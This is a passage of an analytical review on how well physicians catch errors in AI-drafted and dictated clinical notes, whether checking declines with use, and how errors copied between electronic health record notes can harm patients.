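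Some of the errors left in signed notes were easy to see. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had one of these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that some physicians review their notes superficially or not at all. They don't report how many blanks physicians did fill in, so the catch rate for this kind of error can't be calculated.

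Other errors were not apparent from the text alone. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The remaining sentence looked like a normal prescription, but it meant giving the drug around the clock.

The counts by type of error suggest that physicians mostly corrected what looked wrong. They removed 19 of 31 nonsensical phrases, but only 41 of 174 errors in which words were missing and 18 of 99 in which words had been added. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6, while errors about the physical examination stayed at 15. Perhaps physicians read the drug list more carefully than the rest, though with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

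Physicians removed 59% of the errors that remained after transcription in office visit notes, but only 16% of those in discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay. (The paper gives both 128 and 239 as the number of errors in office notes after transcription, but only 128 fits its total.) A single visit may be easier to remember than a hospital stay. Physicians probably had trouble remembering details for all the notes, since they typically signed a note about 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned it.

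### Notes by human scribes

Unlike a dictated note, a scribe's note isn't in words the doctor chose. To see how much scribes differ, Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, showed three filmed visits to five experienced scribes at a women's health clinic in Oregon and compared their notes with a reference note for each visit.

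Only 17% of the facts that the scribes recorded appeared in all five notes, and 26% appeared in just one. The researchers seem to have swapped the names of their two main measures, but their counts show that between 50% and 76% of what a scribe wrote matched the reference note, and that each scribe captured between 38% and 81% of what the reference note contained. A statement that wasn't in the reference note could still have been true. But two of the scribes recorded examination findings for a visit whose video had none, so human scribes, like software, can invent examinations.

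No physician reviewed these notes, so the study shows only how much work a reviewer might have to do. In the emergency departments Berdahl studied, physicians did sign the notes, and having a scribe made little difference to accuracy. Their review therefore doesn't seem to have made scribed notes any better than the notes physicians wrote themselves.

### Four errors in eighteen messages

More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft replies to the questions patients send their doctors through online portals. Biro, who led the test of two commercial AI scribes, also led a 2025 simulation of how well physicians check such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts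 contained errors, and the physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

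Epocrates reports that four drafts contained errors, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. The average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for each error, at least four others edited the draft but left the error in place or didn't fully fix it. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked could therefore easily overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

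Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one error, so at least 14 physicians both sent an error and considered the drafts safe. Biro's team suggests that the 14 good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. Alternatively, the physicians may never have worked out their own answers because the drafts already offered plausible ones.

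All the physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a message, and with only 20 physicians, the difference between five and seven correct responses means little.

### Does a weak check make the result worse?

An earlier study, described in 2024 by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested that a draft influences even a doctor who edits it. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own answers to questions from invented cancer patients, then edited answers by GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The doctors considered 58.3% of the AI drafts fit to send unedited. They judged that 7.1% could harm the patient if sent unedited and 0.6% could be fatal, usually because the draft did not tell the patient to seek care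 urgently.

The edited answers were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the answers the doctors had written themselves. This could mean that the doctors found the extra detail useful, or that they accepted advice they wouldn't have given. The harm figures are for the unedited drafts, so they don't show how often the doctors caught errors.

A study at an Indian eye hospital found evidence for both explanations. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one edited from an AI draft, and one that a surgeon revised by giving the AI instructions. When the surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144.

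Some surgeons left in advice they disagreed with. One draft said that patients could wash their hair in the bath after a week. The surgeon would have said two weeks but let it stand because it was "not completely wrong". When the surgeons edited, they mostly cut or reworded text and rarely added anything. By contrast, one surgeon who had to write from scratch kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" Surgeons may be less likely to ask that when a draft already looks complete.

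Yet other surgeons in the group, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers that began as AI drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. Part of the gap reflects how short the answers written from scratch were, at about 90 characters each compared with 335 when the surgeons edited a draft.

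The surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft they could edit directly, whether or not they changed it. Judging from the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited, which is enough time to read about 60 words. They seem to have read most of the drafts and judged them good enough.

### Discharge summaries and proposed diagnoses

Discharge summaries are harder to check than messages. A message is short, and the patient's question is usually in front of the doctor, but the facts behind a discharge summary are spread over days of notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' accounts of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York with accounts of the same stays by an AI tool built into Epic.

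Ten residents edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each version. Senior physicians then compared the edited pairs. In 52 of 200 comparisons they judged that the physician's version had fewer false statements, in 19 that the AI version did, and in 129 they saw no difference. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete.

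After review, the accounts that began as AI drafts still had more false statements. The residents also changed less of the text in the AI drafts, 31.5% compared with 44.8% in the other drafts. Small and colleagues see this as the first evidence that AI drafts could lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers didn't count the errors before the residents edited the drafts. If the AI drafts started with more false statements, the residents could have removed the same share from both versions and still left more in the AI drafts.

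The conditions were also hard on the residents. They had only three minutes, and the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. It did this because older models could not take in a whole record at once, and the researchers say newer models no longer need this workaround. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the hospital has since linked every fact in a draft to the note it came from.

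Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues gave reviewers a harder job in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). They tested g-AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews a patient by text and then drafts a note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. The system may not give medical advice until a physician approves the draft. Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both working under the same rules.

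Experienced primary care physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They could see the full transcript of the interview beside the note. Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after the edits:

| Who wrote the draft | Cases in which edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 6.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 20% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% |

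Clinicians' edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of the g-AMIE cases. Across all cases, editing did not improve the rated quality of the diagnoses or plans by a statistically significant amount.

The AI drafts were better to begin with, which makes this result less damning for human review. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so reviewers had fewer mistakes to fix. Many of their edits just shortened the note, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A rater who wanted those reasons would mark the edited version down even though it contained no new error.

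The reviewers did much better on invented facts. Vedadi and colleagues examined the edits and found that reviewers consistently corrected statements with no basis in the interview, although the paper doesn't give a catch rate. This is the most encouraging evidence for human review of AI drafts. It fits the idea that reviewers can easily correct a false statement when the evidence is on the same screen, but can improve a weak diagnosis only if they know a better one. The review was slow, however, taking about 60% as long as physicians had taken to do a full text consultation in an earlier study.

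### From draft errors to signed errors

A low catch rate may do little harm if the drafts are good, and a high one may not be enough if they are bad. The relationship is simple accounting:

Errors in signed notes = draft errors × (1 − catch rate) + errors added in editing

In the University of California pilot, 5.3% of drafts had a serious error. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 53 serious errors and editing adds none. If clinicians catch 30% of them, about 37 remain after signing, compared with about 5 if they catch 90%.

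Physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the errors in draft messages, while transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors in dictated notes. But the transcriptionists could check the notes against a recording, and correcting them was their only job. A doctor who reviews a draft between patients may have only memory to check it against.

The count of 53 serious errors leaves out any that the physicians missed. If the drafts contained 80, the physicians caught 66% of them and the other 27 went into the record.

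It also matters whether doctors read the draft at all. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2026 survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the AI's output line by line. If they noticed 60% of the errors in the text they checked and none in the rest, they would catch 42% of all errors. Even if they noticed every error in the text they checked, they would catch only 70%. People probably also overstate how much they check.

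Users who trusted the software more said they checked less of its output, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Less checking could undo some of the benefit of better software. Suppose a new version halves the number of serious errors, from about 53 per 1,000 drafts to 26. If doctors then check less and catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, about 21 errors reach the record either way.

Researchers seldom measure the errors that editing adds, and ignoring these errors makes reviewers look worse at spotting mistakes than they are. In the dictation study, physicians reduced the number of errors from 461 to 328, which implies a catch rate of 29% if they added none. If they introduced 50 new errors, they must have caught 183 of the original ones, or 40%. The distinction matters because more time or better evidence may help doctors who overlook errors, but those who add them may need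 to type less.

Finally, the number of errors in signed notes is hard to judge unless we know how many the doctor would have made alone. In the study where actors secretly recorded their visits, physicians added 1.7 false findings per note without AI. An AI draft with a mediocre review could still be better than a note the doctor wrote alone, as the edited drafts were at the Indian eye hospital.

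### When the doctor has just seen the patient

None of the AI experiments reproduces the conditions under which Dr Lind reviews a draft about Daniel Marsh. Biro's physicians had never met the people who wrote the messages, and no real patient depended on their replies. Dr Lind has just seen Marsh, so she has a good chance of noticing if the draft still lists the lisinopril she replaced.

Meeting the patient doesn't help clinicians catch every error. It wouldn't have helped anyone spot outdated vaccine guidance, because that takes current medical knowledge. The same goes for a diagnosis or test that an AI scribe suggests on its own. If the suggestion is reasonable, Dr Lind may accept it, just as the eye surgeon accepted the advice about washing hair.

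In another way, the messages should have been easier to check than a note. The reviewers could read the patient's description of the symptoms instead of relying on memory, and a primary care physician knows the signs of a blood clot. Most of them still missed the error. Dr Lind has to check her note mainly from memory, and by the evening she may not remember whether she asked Marsh about chest pain.

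The dictation study is the closest match, because the physicians were reviewing notes on their own patients and had said most of the words themselves. They still left uncorrected about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. Familiarity with the patient evidently doesn't guarantee a careful check. But a transcriptionist had already missed those errors, so the same physicians might catch a larger share of the errors in a raw AI draft.

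It is unclear whether doctors are more careful in a simulation than at work. They know that researchers are watching, which should make them more careful, but they also know that a mistake won't hurt anyone. Doctors may also become more complacent when errors are rarer, so catch rates at work could be lower than in Biro's experiment. In the experiment, 4 of 18 drafts were faulty, about four times the share of drafts in which the California physicians found a serious error.

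It isn't yet clear whether doctors correct false statements more often than they add missing facts. Biro's physicians overlooked the outdated vaccine advice about as often as the missing warnings about urgent symptoms. In the dictated notes, physicians corrected a slightly larger share of the errors with missing words than of those with added words. Neither comparison is a good test, because physicians could catch most of those errors without remembering what a patient had said. The eye surgeons added text less often than they cut it, but nobody counted what their drafts had left out.

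To test this properly, researchers could record real visits, put a few known errors and omissions into the AI drafts, and have the doctors who saw the patients review the drafts at their usual pace. The researchers would have to correct anything the doctors missed before the notes entered the record. Until someone does this, a catch rate of 90% looks too optimistic for a doctor working from memory, and the one-third caught by Biro's physicians may be too low for a doctor who has just seen the patient.

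## How much do clinicians change AI drafts, and does checking decline with use?

Physicians keep most of the text in the AI drafts they use, often 80% to 90%, but they discard many drafts. Nobody has shown whether they check less carefully as they get used to the software. The evidence that they accept more text with experience is weaker than it looks, and even if they do accept more, there could be several causes besides less checking.

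### What clinicians change

Most of what we know about the content of edits comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose clinics began piloting two AI scribes in late 2023. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders compared drafts with signed notes from 200 encounters across 33 specialties. They sorted 713 edited passages by what the clinician had changed, and a passage could fall into more than one category. Clinicians changed information about tests, procedures or orders in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. They changed terminology in 11.6% and tone or certainty in 7.2%.

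Some edits look like corrections. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, and another changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Other edits added detail that may not have been in the audio. A hand surgeon replaced a general description of the examination with measurements for individual fingers.

The coders had no recordings and didn't check whether the draft or the edit was right, so the 27.3% is not an error rate for medications. They also looked only at notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged.

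### Why they change it

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 Irvine clinicians, mostly frequent users, why they edit AI drafts. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate. More mentioned specialty detail (25), billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note more professional and quicker to read (26). These counts don't show how much editing each reason explains, but a good deal of it clearly has little to do with catching errors.

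The errors they did describe could be serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them. Several clinicians said the software recorded suspected diagnoses as confirmed. "I say 'possibly this'," one said, and the AI "writes it as if it's definitive".

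A larger Irvine comparison seems to confirm that clinicians restore uncertainty missing from AI drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of draft and signed note sections for hedges, words such as "likely" that express uncertainty. In the passages they reworded, clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed all of it in 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" for "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times.

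But the reworded passages also got longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, and the list of hedges includes common words like "or" and "if". The figures work out to about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase in hedges comes from clinicians writing more. The interviews are better evidence that clinicians soften diagnoses.

Review can add problems to a draft as well as remove them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, found words from a list of stigmatising terms in 21.4% of draft sections and 24.0% of signed ones. This increase needs careful interpretation because the list includes "control", "failure" and "states", which all have ordinary medical uses. "States" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of the net increase. A phrase like "patient states" can cast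 doubt on what the patient said, but many doctors write it out of habit. Clinicians also added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times. These are plainly judgements of the patient, but such additions were rare across the 66,297 sections.

### Some doctors rewrite and others sign

Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) grouped 207 Irvine clinicians by how much the medical and everyday health vocabulary changed between draft and signed note. It classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors, while four made no measurable change in any section. On average, heavy editors' final sections had 142 fewer clinical terms than the drafts, compared with 19 fewer for moderate editors. Differences between groups of specialties were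 not statistically significant, so personal habit may matter more than the type of medicine. Taylor and colleagues found a similarly wide spread in their pilot at the University of California, Davis.

Some clinicians who appear to edit heavily may be discarding drafts instead. Cho and colleagues found that counted terms fell by 28% to 29% between draft and signed note, but in Zhou and colleagues' study of stigmatising language, the average section grew slightly, from 205 to 210 words. Zhou and colleagues had excluded 32,034 of 98,331 drafted sections whose final version was empty, presumably because the clinician hadn't used them. Cho and colleagues don't mention any such exclusion. If they counted unused sections as edited, that could explain much of the fall.

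The 20 emergency doctors in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* mostly added text to the 248 notes they wrote with an AI scribe. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total they deleted about 5% of the AI's words, so about 95% of the AI text survived. That percentage doesn't count the 18,140 words they added, which may include symptoms or findings that the drafts had left out.

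### What British GPs say they correct

The survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 GPs who were using AI scribes in August 2025. Of these GPs, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 44% said they found them in 10% to 30% of their notes. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all the generated documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical. The GPs reported the most trouble when several patients or carers were in the room.

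The GPs who check least may also report the fewest errors. The 41% probably include some who edit for style, since fewer than 41% of GPs said they often found errors. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether GPs correct less after a year with the software.

### Do physicians accept more with experience?

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) is the largest study to follow physicians' acceptance of AI text over time. It tracked 1,868 physicians in a US academic health network from May 2024 to November 2025, as the network gave them access at different times to Abridge, a widely used AI scribe. Physicians accepted about 80% to 90% of the AI text without changing it.

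The paper describes the share of AI text that physicians accept as both stable and rising. In the main charts, physicians accept 80% to 85% as soon as they get the software, and the share then stays about the same. In the appendix, the share is 4.0 percentage points higher in months 2 to 5 than in a physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher in months 6 to 12. The researchers conclude that experienced physicians accept a larger share of the AI's text, which they call "deepening reliance".

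The appendix estimates probably combine two effects, physicians starting to use the software and physicians accepting more of each draft. In another analysis with the same number of observations (27,639), acceptance rose by 80.7 points when physicians got access. A jump that large makes sense only if the months before access count as zero acceptance. The appendix estimates combine the two effects if they include those months too.

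The result for primary care physicians also suggests a mixture. Their estimate for months 6 to 12 is 30.5 points above the first month, but the charts show them accepting 80% to 85% from the start. A rise that large would take acceptance above 100%, so the charts are the better guide. There may also be a small rise, but these figures can't establish it.

The high acceptance rate also covers only the notes that physicians kept. Aslim and colleagues report that physicians kept the AI note in just 29% of sessions, but in their table this figure is an average over physician-months, including months when a physician didn't use the software. If those months count as zero, physicians kept about 41% in the months when they did use it. Physicians could also copy sections into the chart by hand, and it's unclear from the paper whether those count as kept.

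If physicians kept 29% of drafts, as reported, and accepted an average of 83% of the text in the notes they kept, about 24% of all the drafted text reached the record unchanged. A physician who discards every bad draft and signs every good one might be checking carefully and would still have a very high acceptance rate among kept notes.

A UCSF analysis by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues looked at changes in editing more directly. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, cited this conference work at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, under the heading "Is editing behavior changing over time?" The workshop slides show separate results for the history and for the assessment and plan. The analysis doesn't seem to have been published as a full paper. In her takeaways, Yazdany said that automation bias "is a concern" but didn't mention a trend in editing.

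### Why an edit rate might fall

A June commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats low edit rates as proof of lost vigilance. It argues that doctors read drafts less carefully as they come to trust the software, and that this is "exactly what the editing data capture". Its evidence is the low edit rate in the Davis pilot, but that was a single figure for the whole pilot, so it can't show a decline over time.

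Even a real decline in edits could mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians are catching a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 100 of Dr Lind's drafts contain 60 errors in her first month, and she corrects 30 of them. A year later, she corrects only 15 errors in another 100 drafts. She still catches half the errors if the newer drafts contain 30, but only a quarter if they contain 60, and her edits could look the same in both cases.

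Some evidence suggests that clinicians leave errors uncorrected. In the Indian eye hospital study, Sharma and colleagues found that a few surgeons skipped minor corrections when the AI's answer seemed "good enough". Three did a session on their phones and found it awkward to move the cursor or delete long passages, so people may also leave errors because fixing them is a nuisance. In Aslim's study, time spent writing notes kept falling after the first three months, which could mean that physicians were reading less or had learned to use the software.

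The drafts may also have improved. Abridge releases new versions of its models after clinicians compare notes from the new and old versions in blinded tests, though the models don't learn automatically from physicians' edits.

Clinicians also learn to talk in a way that suits the software. Some of those interviewed at Irvine said they describe a rash aloud when the patient points to it, read out examination findings as they go, or recap the plan at the end of the visit. If Dr Lind starts saying "no ankle swelling" during the examination, she no longer has to type it afterwards, so her edit rate falls without her notes getting worse.

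Finally, clinicians may stop using the software where it does badly. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of users used an AI scribe for more than half of their visits. Yazdany doesn't use the software's assessment and plan, because writing that part helps her think. If she once used it and rewrote most of it, stopping would have lowered her edit rate.

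All of these could happen at once. More editing also doesn't guarantee a better note. Vedadi and colleagues report that physicians who reviewed drafts by g-AMIE and by the humans it was compared with saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the time, but their edits brought no significant improvement overall.

### What data would settle it

Each explanation predicts something different besides a lower edit rate:

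| Possible cause | What researchers should also find |
|---|---|
| Clinicians check less | Drafts contain as many errors as before, but more of them reach signed notes |
| Drafts improve | Drafts contain fewer errors for new and experienced users alike |
| Clinicians speak to suit the software | In the same month, experienced users' drafts have fewer omissions than new users' drafts |
| Clinicians use the software selectively | The edit rate stays the same for similar visits and the same note sections |

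To test these, researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same clinicians in their first month and again about a year later. Someone other than those clinicians has to count the errors in the draft and the signed note. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month would help separate the effects of experience from those of software updates, since an update usually reaches both groups at about the same time. The network that Aslim's team studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, so a hospital would have to plan such a study in advance.

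The signed note can't serve as the reference standard for AI drafts, because a draft that a clinician signs unread would get a perfect score. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), a study at the telehealth company Included Health, treated clinicians' submitted notes as the truth because clinicians are required to review every draft thoroughly.

Sorting the edits would also help. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a way to separate changes to AI-drafted hospital summaries that most clinicians would make from changes that reflect personal preference. There would be little reason to worry if only the personal changes became rarer, but if clinicians made fewer of the changes most colleagues would make, and the drafts had not improved, they would probably be checking less.

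Software logs could be a more direct sign of checking. Abridge lets physicians highlight part of a note and see the matching passage of the transcript, so the company could count how often they do this. A decline in these look-ups would suggest that physicians are checking less, but it wouldn't prove it, because a doctor who remembers the visit well can check a sentence without opening the transcript.

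### A longer trend in copied text

Growing reliance on ready-made text has been documented for much longer with copy-paste than with AI drafts. Between 2017 and 2022, residents in the Oregon intensive care unit copied more and more of their notes and typed less. The log records where text came from but not whether anyone read it, so it can't be used to tell whether residents checked less each year. The researchers counted errors only in notes from 2022, so they can't tell whether accuracy fell as copying grew.

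The two trends also measure different things: the copied share is a share of the finished note, while the accepted share is a share of the draft. Neither measures vigilance directly. The copied share can rise because a resident typed less, even if the resident reviewed the pasted text just as carefully. A resident also has to act to add copied text, whereas an AI draft stays as it is unless the doctor changes it. If clinicians do become less careful, this could make it happen faster with AI drafts than it did with copy-paste, but no study has compared the two.

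## Do errors spread from one note to the next, and do they harm patients?

Copied errors can spread through a record for years, and in a few documented cases the patient was seriously harmed. Nobody knows how often this happens. In the most direct count, which used primary care visits from 2006 and 2007, copying mistakes contributed to about 3% of diagnostic errors. Language models that read a chart can also pass on doubtful statements, although the evidence is new and comes from altered records.

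### How an abbreviation became a blood clot

An elderly man came to an emergency department with new chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", which doctors usually read as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but he had never had one. *Copy and Paste in ED*, an article on the risks of copying in emergency care, explains that many years earlier a clinician had used "PE" to mean "physical examination". Someone pasted it into his past medical history by mistake, and others carried it forward.

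AHRQ PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (2018), published on a US federal agency's patient-safety website, describes a patient whose record wrongly listed a pulmonary embolism. Doctors gave him an unnecessary CT scan to look for a second clot. The original case report, AHRQ PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, states that the error did him no harm. Staff added "This patient never had a pulmonary embolism" to his record.

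In the first note, the two letters had a date, an author and surrounding text that probably made their meaning clear. Pasting them into another section removed all of that. The entry then had the date and signature of each new note it appeared in, so an old mistake looked like something the latest doctor had checked.

Each new copy also made the entry look better supported. A doctor who found "PE" in ten notes by five colleagues could reasonably think that five people had asked the patient about it, when perhaps none had. Suppose a doctor taking a history records a clot by mistake in one of every 100 patients. If two doctors ask separately, they will both make that mistake in about one of every 10,000 patients. If the second copies from the first, both notes will be wrong in one of every 100, however many doctors sign later copies.

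Steinkamp and colleagues traced nearly half of duplicated text to a different author, so copies often have a new signature. The source can sometimes still be found. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* that Epic's databases link a note to the earlier notes its author copied from, and that upgrades in the late 2010s made this information easier for clinicians to see. But a reader has to think to look for the source, and may have to go back through several notes to find it.

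Even an obvious mistake can persist. AHRQ PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 56-year-old man whose record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. A doctor new to the practice noticed the mistake only because the man was moving away and had asked for his records. Clinic staff worked out that the history belonged to his wife, who often came to appointments with him. A plausible wrong diagnosis could presumably go uncorrected for at least as long.

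### When copied text hides a problem

Copying can also make a plan look like something that has already happened. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who went into hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. She had once had a pulmonary embolism after hip surgery. The intern wrote in the last line of the admission note that the patient would receive heparin injections to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered them.

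According to American Medical News (2013), the note was then pasted forward four days in a row, and a resident and an attending physician signed it, apparently believing that she was getting the drug. She went home without ever receiving it and was back in hospital two days later with a pulmonary embolism.

Copying didn't cause the missing order, but it made the omission harder to notice. The line about heparin was written on the first day as a plan that somebody still had to carry out, but by the fourth day it looked like a description of her treatment. Heparin reduces the risk of clots but doesn't prevent all of them, so she might have had the embolism anyway.

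AHRQ PSNet also describes a 38-year-old man who crashed his motorcycle. On his sixth day in hospital, an MRI showed a small amount of blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck, but no progress note mentioned it. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examinations, including the phrase "moves all extremities", because the software had filled them in from an earlier note.

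On day 9 a nurse recorded that he couldn't move his legs and that the team was aware. He didn't have another MRI until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

Several things went wrong here besides copying. Scott MacDonald of UC Davis Health, who wrote the commentary on the case, suggests that the nurse may have told the wrong team, or nobody. Doctors may also find it hard to review nurses' notes, and MacDonald cites a study in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20% of them. But anyone who relied on the surgical team's notes would have read that the patient's movement was normal for six days. The copied text also makes any later investigation harder, because nobody can tell from the notes whether a doctor examined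 his legs on those days.

### How often does copying contribute to harm?

We can't answer these questions from published cases, because people tend to write up the memorable ones. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, reviewed the research and found few studies of harm from copying. Most of the examples were single cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) made the most direct count in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*. They searched records at two US health systems for primary care visits followed within 14 days by a return visit or an unexpected hospital stay. Physicians then read samples of these records, and some from other visits, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors.

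In 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%), the clinician had pasted an earlier progress note into the note for the visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in 5 of those 14 cases (35.7%), or 2.6% of all the diagnostic errors. Failure to review earlier documentation was much more common, at 29 cases (15.3%). Doctors may skip old notes partly because they contain so much repeated text, but the study didn't examine that.

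The true share could be higher. Singh and colleagues counted copying into the note for that visit, so they could have missed a doctor who was misled by an error that somebody else had copied years before. The emergency doctor who read "PE", for example, could have been misled without copying anything. Doctors also copy more now than they did in 2007. But the reviewers looked for copying only in cases with a diagnostic error, so without a figure for other visits, we can't tell from the 7.4% whether copying makes a diagnostic error more likely.

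Malpractice claims are a poorer guide to frequency, because few people sue over a mistake that did little damage. In *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019) found moderate or severe harm in more than 80% of the cases they analysed. That figure depends more on which patients sue than on how dangerous a typical error in the record is.

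Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, reviewed claims over missed or wrong diagnoses that insurers had linked to the record system. Physicians confirmed that 199 concerned a diagnosis and judged that the record system may have contributed to the error in 122 of them. Nearly all of the 122 involved testing, such as a problem ordering a test or interpreting its result. Only eight involved a documentation error. The researchers didn't count copying separately, so it could account for all eight or none, and they may have put some copying mistakes in other categories.

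Copying plays a larger role in an insurer's own figures. The Doctors Company's *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* lists copied or pre-filled text as an issue in 29 of 216 claims involving electronic records (13%). That category covers templates as well as copy-paste, and the 216 claims include only those in which the record system played a part.

CRICO, which insures Harvard's medical institutions, considers copying a rare factor in claims. However, Amy Germond, a claims manager quoted in CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, says more than half of the closed cases involving copying end in a payment. A payment doesn't prove that the copied text hurt anyone. An insurer might settle even if the care was good, because an obviously copied examination could make a jury doubt the rest of the notes.

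Associations between copying and bad outcomes are weaker evidence still. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication with readmissions and hospital-acquired infections, but both could occur because the patients were sicker. A patient who spends three weeks in intensive care has many more daily notes for clinicians to copy than one who leaves after three days, and also spends more days with catheters and breathing tubes, which can cause infections. An infection prolongs the stay, which creates more notes to copy.

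An analysis of 7,844 notes on 50 patients at a large academic medical centre cannot establish whether copying contributes to hospital-acquired conditions, because all 50 patients had one. Among their discharge summaries, 54% shared text with other discharge summaries, but the rate might have been just as high for patients without such a condition. Copying was also more common in the discharge summaries of patients who had stayed longer, which makes it hard to separate any effect of copying from the effects of a long stay. A better study would compare equally ill patients whose doctors copied different amounts before any infection began.

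### When software reads the old notes

Some AI scribes use the chart as well as the recording, so they can repeat errors from old notes. Abridge, the scribe that Aslim and colleagues studied, draws on earlier visit notes and existing diagnoses. If Dr Lind's April note still listed lisinopril, such a scribe could write in June that Marsh "continues lisinopril", even if nobody had mentioned the drug during the visit.

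Abridge also checks its drafts against the transcript and tries to correct or remove claims that the conversation doesn't support. In the company's own tests, this check detected 97% of invented statements. It might also catch the lisinopril, but that drug is in the chart rather than invented by the software, so the 97% may not apply.

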